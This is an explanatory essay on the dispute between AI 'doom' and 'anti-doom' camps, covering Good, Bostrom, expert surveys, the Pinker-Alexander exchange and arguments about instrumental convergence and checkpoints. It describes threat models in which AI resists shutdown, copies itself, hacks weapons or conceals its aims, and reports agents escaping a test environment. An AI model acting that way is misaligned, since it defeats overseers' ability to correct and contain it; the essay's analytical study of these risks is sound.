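# Developer responsibility for remote AI risks, and the dispute between the doom and anti-doom camps

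## What is the dispute about, and how did the camps form?

The dispute over remote AI risks is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control and kill or disempower humanity, and what the companies that build it owe everyone else if it could. Many experts think such a disaster will never happen. People who think companies don't have to guard against it often have reasons that contradict one another, while people who think they do disagree about whether the companies should be building the technology at all.

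### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm that humanity would survive, which some laws define by a number of deaths or an amount of damage. Most people who fear an existential catastrophe from AI expect it to come through loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. They usually attribute this to misalignment, where a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. They worry most about superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, because a misaligned superintelligence could presumably get around attempts to switch it off. A person's P(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe.

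A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety framework, if it has one, is a published set of rules stating which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Strict liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, even if one was not careless.

Little of this vocabulary is neutral. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that discriminatory policing is not a safety issue for the people subjected to it. "Misalignment" can likewise be a euphemism for a biased decision about someone's job or credit score. "Existential" is also used for dangers to the existence of a particular person or community.

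### What "exotic" can mean

An exotic risk is a possible harm from AI that critics find far-fetched, whether because it has no precedent, seems very unlikely, or depends on a mechanism that nobody has yet seen at work. One of these can easily be true without the others. The Moon landing of 1969 had no precedent, but by that summer it was not unlikely. A large asteroid strike is very unlikely in any given century, but it has happened before and physicists understand well how it does its damage.

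Five risks that recur in the debate differ a good deal on these points:

| Risk | Without precedent? | Very unlikely? | Mechanism unseen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions about jobs, credit or policing | No, it happens now | No | No |
| AI-aided cyberattack | Not any longer | No | No |
| AI-aided pathogen | No known outbreak, though people have made biological weapons without AI | Disputed | In part: the biology is familiar, the size of AI's contribution is disputed |
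| Loss of control | Yes, for a lasting or large-scale loss | Disputed | In part: misaligned behaviour exists, a system that people can never rein in does not |
| Extinction | Yes | Disputed, and the centre of the quarrel | Yes, as a complete chain of events |

In 2009, the risk in the cyberattack row would have counted as exotic because it had no known precedent. That year, a panel of AI researchers considered whether criminals or hostile governments might use AI in malicious software. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that to their knowledge no such effort had yet occurred, though it was "not difficult to imagine". They recommended working on defences before any evidence of crime appeared. Less than two decades later, such attacks have happened. But they were easy to extrapolate from computer viruses that already existed,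 so they lend only modest support to predictions of something much stranger.

No species could survive to record its own extinction, so the lack of a precedent is almost no evidence of how likely extinction is. To dismiss the risk, a critic has to argue that it is improbable or that the proposed mechanism would not work.

### More than two camps

In the debate's crude shorthand, the doom camp thinks AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and the anti-doom camp rejects that claim. Each camp includes people with conflicting views.

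Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. He wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares, president of the research institute Yudkowsky founded. The institute wants an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better. Dario Amodei shares Yudkowsky's fear but builds the technology. *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an article by the news agency AFP published by eNCA, reports that he left the AI company OpenAI and co-founded a rival, Anthropic, because he felt OpenAI was not taking AI's potential and dangers seriously enough. Critics call it hypocrisy to build a technology he fears. Yudkowsky thinks a responsible developer would stop, while Amodei thinks it would carry on with more care than its rivals.

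On the other side, accelerationists want AI built faster because they think its benefits outweigh its dangers. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is the best known. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, argues that safety rules would crush small companies. AFP puts Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in the same group.

Sceptics about AI's abilities reject the doom claim because they doubt that present methods are leading to AI powerful enough to make it true. The most prominent is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and has for years called their warnings overblown. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) distinguish such sceptics, who accept that AI carries some risk but question how much, from "denialists", who dismiss the subject entirely. They oppose both groups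 and try to refute the arguments they survey, but the distinction is fair.

Present-harm critics, including the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, want AI restrained because of the harm it already does, and they think talk of extinction misdirects attention. Bender suggested in 2023 that powerful people are preoccupied with extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them until it has hurt everyone else.

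People who reject doom disagree with each other about AI. Accelerationists promise benefits that depend on AI being enormously powerful, while sceptics about its abilities doubt that it will be. Andreessen is closer to Yudkowsky than to LeCun on AI's power, and Bender is closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen on regulation. Bristow and colleagues find that present-harm critics and people working on AI's long-range dangers support many of the same policies, and that both groups think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously.

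According to the same account, those two groups differ mainly in how likely they think out-of-control AI is. One group thinks that if the technology keeps developing, people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. The other thinks this is very unlikely or impossible for the foreseeable future. Their values also differ. Researchers who study long-term risks tend to add up everyone's interests, including those of future generations, while the critics give priority to people who are already worst off. The two groups would therefore still disagree to some extent even if they agreed on the probabilities.

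The camps also disagree about how much freedom developers have, which affects what can be asked of them. In the stereotypes that Bristow and colleagues describe, critics focused on present harms hold that developers have a great deal of say over what AI does to society and should answer for it. People who fear the largest disaster tend to think that geopolitics and commercial competition leave any single company less choice, so they expect less of developers' voluntary decisions. This is Bristow and colleagues' interpretation of the dispute, offered as a pair of caricatures that they go on to criticise. It fits the older texts, but readers cannot check all of it because some references were withheld to protect individuals.

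### From Good to the Mars comparison

The idea behind the doom camp's case predates the camps. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the war, described it in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He said the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

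The better-known version came a few years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though other writers usually date it to 1965). Good began by declaring that man's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

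James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, calls this a proof, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that each round of improvement is harder than the last, in which case the explosion fizzles. Barrat also reports a change in Good's outlook that most retellings leave out. In 1998 Good wrote a short biography of himself for an award ceremony, where nobody read it aloud. In it he said that "survival" in his old opening sentence should probably be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He thought people were lemmings. Barrat presents this as a late reversal, but the 1959 passage suggests a milder change, since Good had named extermination as a possible outcome from the start and only later came to expect it. His reason, that rivalry leaves nobody free to stop, is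 the one Bristow and colleagues attribute to people who share his fears today.

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the first organisation devoted to the danger of AI, but its original aim was to speed up AI's development. According to the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he realised between 2000 and 2003 that getting smarter-than-human AI to share human values would be a problem, and most of its research shifted to that. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's argument and gives the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The investor Peter Thiel helped pay for the institute's early conferences, and AFP now describes the accelerationists as aligned with him.

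Academic AI researchers were unimpressed. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), their scientific society, convened the panel that Horvitz and Selman chaired. It met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to consider the dangers of recombinant DNA. Panel members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control, and one subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were. But they wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study its likelihood.

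They were calm partly because of the state of the field. Horvitz and Selman contrasted AI researchers, who called their own progress somewhat disappointing, with the biologists of 1975, who faced a sudden new power to modify genes and had halted some of their experiments. In a later slide presentation, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings of 2008 and 2009 had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as too alarmist. Five years later, he reported, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. He gave no count to support "a good fraction", but he is a useful witness because he co-chaired the sceptical panel.

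In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the argument to a wide public. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* traces its starting point to Good. Bostrom argued that a superintelligent system might do almost unlimited harm and that people should start working on the problem well in advance. He said explicitly that he was not predicting a breakthrough soon.

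Early in 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the anti-doom camp a lasting comparison. He told the interviewer in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could work on it productively now. Ng was claiming both that no realistic path led from existing software to this kind of danger and that even a real danger can be too distant for people to do useful work on today.

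He pointed to translation systems as evidence that the path was missing, since they had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people. Machine translation has since improved too much for the example to support his point in that way, but his observation that people learn from far less data is harder to dismiss. The harm he did worry about was job loss.

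The usual reply to Ng's Mars comparison, which Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy repeat, is that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are spending heavily to make AI more capable. A closer comparison would be a plan to settle Mars without considering what the settlers will breathe. The reply answers Ng's point about usefulness better than his point about the missing path.

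Ng used the comparison again in March 2016. Fortune (2016) quotes him as saying that he had no objection to other people starting committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it". He had already served on a group much like such a committee. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists him as a participant, along with Oren Etzioni, who was at the centre of the next exchange.

### The quarrel over what experts think

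In 2016, Etzioni, a well-known AI researcher, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had asked AI researchers when they expected superintelligence, and 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that these researchers did not see a threat.

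The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni's single question was about timing, not about a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was surprised to be counted among the unworried. Bostrom had asked highly cited researchers about harm, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or catastrophic outcome. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore climate change, because its worst effects are decades away. They recalled that Lord Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

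They were plainly right about the survey, because a question about dates cannot measure whether people believe there is a danger. The Rutherford story is weaker evidence, since eminent scientists have also been right to dismiss things, and those cases are less memorable. In his response, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump, maintained that claims about AI risk need data behind them, and left the remaining disagreement for time to settle. The exchange did show how easily a claim that something won't happen soon can be retold as a claim that it isn't dangerous.

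### 2023: two statements and a movement

The argument reached the general public after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but no such pause followed. Researchers who themselves wanted AI restrained also sharply criticized the letter. According to Bristow and colleagues, they objected that it gave speculative risks too much weight and passed over harms the industry was already causing. The split between present-harm critics and the doom camp had existed for years, but their criticism made it visible to outsiders.

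The second text, the Statement on AI Risk, asked for much less. Published in May 2023 by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, it says in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It names no measure or deadline. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. After that, the heads of three leading developers could hardly claim to be unaware of the danger, though the statement did not commit them to any action.

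The opposing impulse became known as effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of whose members had taken up AI risk. The earliest known e/acc text is a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous authors. In December 2023, *Forbes* identified one of them, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer. The founders argue from thermodynamics that the universe tends toward greater entropy and that life speeds this up by using energy, so spreading life and using more energy serves the universe's purpose. It is hard to see how a physical tendency could create an obligation, but the founders' practical claims don't depend on this argument. They claim that existential risk from AI is negligible, and that if it were not, many AI systems competing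 in a free market would contain it better than a central regulator could. Andreessen and Tan both added "e/acc" to their public profiles.

### Who calls whom a doomer

Followers of e/acc call their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. "Doomer" was already used in the 2000s for people on internet forums who expected dwindling oil supplies to bring down civilisation, and a cartoon of a despairing young man spread the word further from about 2018. It suggests someone who has given up, so it poorly describes people who lobby for treaties. Amodei has publicly objected to the label.

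Other terms in the dispute are also contested. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined TESCREAL, an acronym for a group of overlapping ideologies that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. They think the doom camp's worldview grew out of these ideologies. Researchers in that camp reply that the term lumps together different ideas and is unfair to the people who hold them. Torres also applies it to e/acc, so it covers both Yudkowsky and Verdon. People on every side criticize P(doom), a term the doom camp itself uses, as subjective or alarmist.

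### The map in September 2026

On 15 September 2026, AFP published a guide to the "AI wars" that divided the participants into three groups. It listed Amodei, Hinton, Bengio, Tegmark and Yudkowsky as doomers. Its accelerationists were Andreessen, Tan, Huang and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, with LeCun added at the end. It placed Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Altman's OpenAI in a cautious middle group of large companies. On the same day, Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) summed up the dispute as one between Amodei, who warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Huang, who called that nonsense.

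AFP's map shows fairly well who was arguing in public that month, but it is a poor guide to what they believed. It sorts its outer groups by opinion and its middle by conduct, so it separates Altman and Amodei although both signed the extinction statement. It places LeCun among the accelerationists, although he rejects doom for a different reason than they do. It omits the present-harm critics, who had led the attack on the pause letter three years earlier. In the guide, eNCA reports that most of those now sounding the alarm come from inside the AI companies, academia, or both, which is a real change from the warnings that Selman's panel thought overblown, since those had come from outside the field.

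## Why do critics call these risks exotic, and how do the replies fare?

Warnings about AI now come largely from inside the field, but the argument behind them has changed little since Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and many critics still find it far-fetched. They often point to a thought experiment of Bostrom's, which O'Connell (2026) retells in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*. A stationery company tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paper clips as possible, and the AI turns all available matter, including people, into paper clips or the machinery for making them. O'Connell calls the story deliberately absurd and says it never convinced him. But Bostrom meant it to illustrate a general argument, whose strength doesn't depend on the paper clips.

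### The argument for danger

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, give a version of the argument that, slightly rearranged, has four steps:

1. **Capability grows.** Companies keep making AI more capable. Once AI can do AI research, each improvement may speed up the next, as Good described.
2. **Aims are hard to specify.** King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat. People who give a powerful system an aim could make the same kind of mistake.
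3. **Most aims make power and self-preservation useful.** A system can't make paper clips, or cure cancer, after somebody has switched it off. Money and computing power help with almost any task. Bostrom's name for this is instrumental convergence: whatever an AI ultimately aims at, it will tend to adopt the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, keeping its aims unchanged and acquiring resources.
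4. **Control may then fail.** People notice that the system isn't doing what they meant, and try to correct it or switch it off. It has a reason to resist, and if it is far more capable than they are, it probably succeeds.

These steps don't require the machine to hate anyone. They also leave out the simpler danger that people might deliberately use AI to do harm. Swoboda and colleagues treat this separately and cite an experiment in which researchers took an AI system meant for designing medicines and had it generate thousands of possible chemical weapons instead. Several of the objections below don't apply to that danger, because a terrorist using AI would already have a motive to do harm.

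### Is intelligence one quantity?

In the autumn of 2026, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued publicly about these risks with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he thinks formal debates reward zingers, but he maintained that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the paper clips. Alexander (2026) answered in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) followed in November with a much longer reply.

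Pinker, as Alexander quotes him, complains that the doom camp treats intelligence as a quantity of power. They place animals, dull people and clever people on a single scale, then extend it to a machine that knows everything. Pinker thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that however clever it is, it can learn about the world only by observing it and running experiments.

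Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* puts the complaint more sharply. In 2015 Bostrom told an interviewer that gorillas' fate depends on what people do, because people are more intelligent, and that more intelligent machines could have similar power over people. The essay asks which abilities would produce that power, and how they would work against people who resisted. It also points out that researchers mean different things by "intelligence". François Chollet defines it as efficiency at acquiring new skills, while Bostrom means something like skill at finding means to an end, and podcast guests who say that AI will be "smarter" usually don't specify which meaning they intend.

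Alexander replies that he only needs the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. If later models keep improving, they will at some point be more intelligent than people. He agrees that the improvement will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect it to stop just short of human ability. He also cites evidence that abilities tend to be correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and comparisons between species. Among AI models of different generations, the ones that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without specific training.

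The AI part of this is weak evidence for a single property called intelligence. Newer models have had more data and computing power than older ones, so they would probably be better at both translation and forecasting even if the two skills had nothing else in common. Hanania, a commentator who discussed the subject with Pinker by email, suggested that the long fight over *g* has primed people to imagine a single scale that includes both species and machines. He may well be right, but the first step of Alexander's argument doesn't need a single scale. It holds if more investment makes models better at nearly everything.

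Alexander also reviews Pinker's predictions. By his account, Pinker already doubted in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would become much more intelligent. In 2022 they argued about a finding by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't correctly answer how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander expected larger models to get such questions right and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker observed that AI couldn't infer that somebody alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

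An opponent picked these examples, and doubting exponential improvement isn't the same as predicting no improvement. Even so, the record is poor, and Pinker has partly conceded this. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarises press coverage of his September letter in *哈佛大学心理学家*. According to that summary, he admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't expect AI companies to release products so recklessly. His wrong predictions are a good reason to discount his forecasts of what AI won't be able to do, but they have less bearing on his claim that ability at many tasks doesn't amount to power over people.

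Other critics expect progress to stall for technical reasons. Marcus doubts that larger language models will ever learn to plan, and LeCun has long argued that language models lack an adequate model of the physical world and that human-level AI will need a different design. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that such obstacles may hold for decades but probably not for millennia. That answer is reasonable for their question, which is whether humanity will survive the next few thousand years. For a company deciding what to build this year, the possibility that the obstacles will hold for decades matters more.

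Cappelen and colleagues also argue that the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. Millions of AIs at roughly human level might be enough if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. Bostrom avoids the problem of defining superintelligence by imagining a mind that thinks the same thoughts as a person, but a trillion times faster.

So Pinker is right about the all-knowing machine. Thinking faster doesn't shorten an experiment that takes a month, which makes the most sudden takeover stories less believable. But the argument for danger only requires machines that are very good at a few things, such as planning, breaking into computers and persuading people, and it's hard to see why a machine couldn't be good at those.

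### Why would a machine want power?

Pinker's other well-known objection is about motives. In 2022, he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination", in a passage that commenters discuss in the Alignment Forum thread *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. On this view, people want status and power because ancestors who wanted them left more descendants, and software has no such ancestry. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued similarly in a 2019 article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, that AI has no survival instinct or impulse to dominate because it never had to evolve.

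The commenters reply that Pinker has overlooked instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, the journalist Clark explains that the machine doesn't need a desire for domination, only "competence aimed at a goal". A paperclip maximiser, for example, would take over the steel industry to get steel.

This reply is correct about what the doom camp claims, and Pinker's version of the objection does miss it, but that doesn't show that instrumental convergence is true. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that the term has always been defined so vaguely that it hardly predicts anything, and that confident predictions about behaviour made before anyone had data have usually failed. Arepo admits to not being an expert, but the complaint about vagueness has some force. The third step of the argument supports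 the near-truism that most aims make power useful much better than it supports the prediction that most AI systems will seize power. The prediction is a much stronger claim, because a system might have many aims at once, or only weak ones, or a strong aversion to breaking rules.

The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* raises a similar worry about the word "want". It complains that Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether a chess program wants to win, then dismiss the question as one about dictionaries. The essay argues that the answer affects what we should predict. It probably does, but not in the way the essay suggests. A chess program will predictably protect its queen whether or not it's conscious. But we can't predict from its play that it would try to stop somebody unplugging the computer, because its calculations include nothing outside the board. Step three therefore depends on how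 much of the world a system takes into account when it plans, which seems to have little to do with consciousness.

Pinker's contrast between evolved and designed minds is also less clear-cut than it looks. In Mounk's *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, the writer Robert Wright compares training a language model to evolution as much as to learning. Developers keep adjusting the model toward whatever scores well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and find out afterwards how it behaves. But training rewards different traits from those natural selection favoured on the savannah, so the comparison doesn't show that models will behave like alpha males. A model that scores well for pleasing users should become good at pleasing them, which has its own dangers.

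Language models might also pick up human drives second-hand. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Mounk mentions the suggestion that models could learn how to behave from the many stories in their training data about AI taking over the world. The interview also covers the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment to look for help with the test. This is a small example of the pattern in step three. The agents acquired access they weren't meant to have because it was useful for their task, and there was no sign of a human drive behind it. But breaking into a computer for a better score falls far short of securing one's own survival against all of humanity.

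The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, offers a different reassurance. She doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, however, holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final aim. Con artists, for example, understand their victims' wishes without caring about them. Mitchell's remark still weakens the Midas story in step two, because today's language models grasp what people mean far better than a literal-minded genie would. The remaining worry is that a system could understand what its developers wanted but have been accidentally trained to aim at something else.

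The objection from evolution mostly fails against the actual argument for AI risk, though it does answer films about vengeful robots. Critics who go further have identified the part of the argument that relies most on theory, which is how strongly AI systems tend to seek power. That depends on how people train them, and researchers can test it.

### Would people notice in time?

Suppose that dangerous AI is possible and that it would tend to resist control. Many critics still think people would stop it. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker imagined a malevolent and all-powerful Doomsday Computer and gave a short solution: "don't build one". Blake Richards and three colleagues argued in 2023 that there would be plenty of later chances too. A superintelligence would at first need people to supply its electricity and its chips, so it would have reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only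 in a fully automated economy, which is far off and which societies could decide against at many points along the way. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't simply notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, though mainly from people misusing AI.)

Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. They reconstruct it as a claim that a threatening superintelligence could arise only after people had passed several distinct points, at each of which they could step in:

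- building the superintelligence at all;
- giving up control of the resources it runs on;
- automating the whole economy;
- letting it have access to weapons of mass destruction;
- failing to shut it down once it became a threat.

They think checkpoints are nearly worthless once a superintelligence has been built, because it could make money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion, and hack into weapons facilities without anyone granting it access. Before anyone tried to switch it off, it could have copied itself to many places or become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos.

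Much of this follows from the definition of superintelligence. But even a system that planned better than any general would need people or robots to run the chip factories. Dependence on people is a real constraint while it lasts. According to Robbins (2026), whose *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* is a satirical verdict on the exchange in the novelist's voice, Pinker treats this dependence as a kind of insurance, whereas Alexander expects people to hand over control. Alexander's worry seems more plausible than the hacking story, because it requires nothing stranger than companies and armies looking for an advantage.

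Swoboda and colleagues think a checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is a better option, but they doubt that it would work either. People would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, but AI models have developed abilities that their makers didn't foresee, and the tools for looking inside a model can give plausible but wrong explanations. Everyone able to build a superintelligence would also have to agree not to. No laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 open letter asked for, and if companies wouldn't pause while profits were small, Swoboda and colleagues see little reason to expect them to pause later.

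They wrote this in January 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended some of their work for a time in 2026. Those suspensions show that developers can stop, at least briefly, when something has visibly gone wrong. They barely test the harder cases, in which a rival carries on or nothing has visibly gone wrong. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, the AI waits until researchers appear to have solved the alignment problem.

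Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, makes the best case for optimism here. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate with the podcaster Shapira, he says that bad things can happen without ending humanity, and that people then get a chance to stop worse ones. Shapira answers that Korman is imagining somebody at each AI company with a big red button, and says he can't see who that person is. Failing that, Korman says, a government could bomb the data centre. They are partly addressing different questions, because Korman is describing what people could do and Shapira is asking whose job it is to do it. Cappelen and colleagues build a strategy on Korman's hope, arguing that if accidents come first, campaigners should use them to win a ban. But they add that a ban would have to last for thousands of years, against the interests of anyone who could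 profit by breaking it. They cite the treaties on chemical weapons and the taboo on human cloning as models of success.

Some critics add that AI is dangerous only in combination with ordinary human failings, like carelessness and believing the hype, so fixing those would be enough and nobody would need to study takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if "human failings" covers every bad decision that leads to a disaster, the claim is true of all technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. If the term refers to particular failings, they argue, somebody has to study the disasters to find out which failings matter.

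People would probably intervene against a threat that grew slowly and visibly, but it's much less clear that they would catch a sudden or concealed one. A developer is badly placed to rely on the objection that somebody will notice, because its own staff are the people most likely to see trouble first, and noticing it is their job.

### Is AI a normal technology?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a separate species about to overtake humanity. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Their main claim is that turning a new method into useful products takes longer than inventing it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work takes longer still. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric power.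 If AI spreads like that, its effects will unfold over decades, and institutions will have time to adapt.

They also separate capability from power. An extremely capable system can still have little power if people limit what it's allowed to do, and they think there are many ways to limit it that don't depend on giving it the right values. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* takes a similar view, comparing AI with railways, aviation and nuclear energy, which governments handled with clear standards and independent expertise.

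Slow adoption would certainly help against some dangers. Millions of AIs can't run the economy and the weapons until people have put them in those roles, and if hospitals and armies take decades to do so, they'll see many failures on a small scale first. The essay is a useful corrective to predictions of upheaval within a year or two, and it explains where Korman's chances to learn could come from.

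But some dangers can arise before customers adopt a new model. A terrorist group could use one within days of getting it. AI companies are likely to be the earliest users of AI for AI research, so the feedback in step one could run inside a few laboratories before other organizations had adopted the technology. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were taking a test, not working for customers. Swoboda and colleagues also argue against treating AI as one more technology among many, because if superintelligent AI does pose an existential risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. Engineers made aircraft safe by studying crashes, and the same method works for AI as long as people survive the failures, but it can't prevent extinction if the first failure is the one that causes it.

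The essay therefore works better as a forecast about the economy than as an argument that the largest risks are negligible. A defender of the essay could reply that a system confined to a laboratory has little power to do harm, but that reply depends on the laboratory keeping the system confined.

### Too many assumptions?

Perhaps the most natural objection to the whole argument is that too many things have to go wrong in turn. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker saying that the doom camp starts with a couple of assumptions and builds a chain of abstract reasoning on them, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". When an outcome requires several uncertain things to happen, their probabilities multiply, so the outcome's probability shrinks quickly as more are added.

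The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, did this sum himself in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He split the argument into six premises, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI that plans and acts in the world with advanced skill and strategic awareness | 65% | 65% |
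| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| It's much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

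So Pinker is right that the argument is a chain of assumptions, and that each uncertain assumption lowers the probability of the conclusion. But Carlsmith's six assumptions, most of them far from certain, still left a probability of about one in twenty, and he later raised his estimate to more than one in ten. Most people wouldn't call a one-in-twenty chance of an airliner crashing exotic. To get a negligible probability, a critic has to argue that at least one of the steps is very improbable, rather than just count the steps.

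Chains can also err in the other direction, by understating the risk. People are rarely comfortable giving any step a probability of 99 per cent, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the result. Ten steps at 90 per cent each multiply to about 35 per cent. Carlsmith's chain also covers only one route to disaster, and only up to 2070, so deliberate misuse and later disasters would need separate estimates.

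Cappelen and colleagues turn the structure round. They ask how humanity might *survive*, and find four main ways:

- scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity;
- humanity bans the research;
- powerful AI has aims that don't lead it to destroy people;
- people can reliably detect and disable any system that does have such aims.

They picture the four safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, a common image in accident prevention. Each slice has holes, but disaster gets through only where the holes in all four line up. If each safeguard fails half the time, and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6 per cent.

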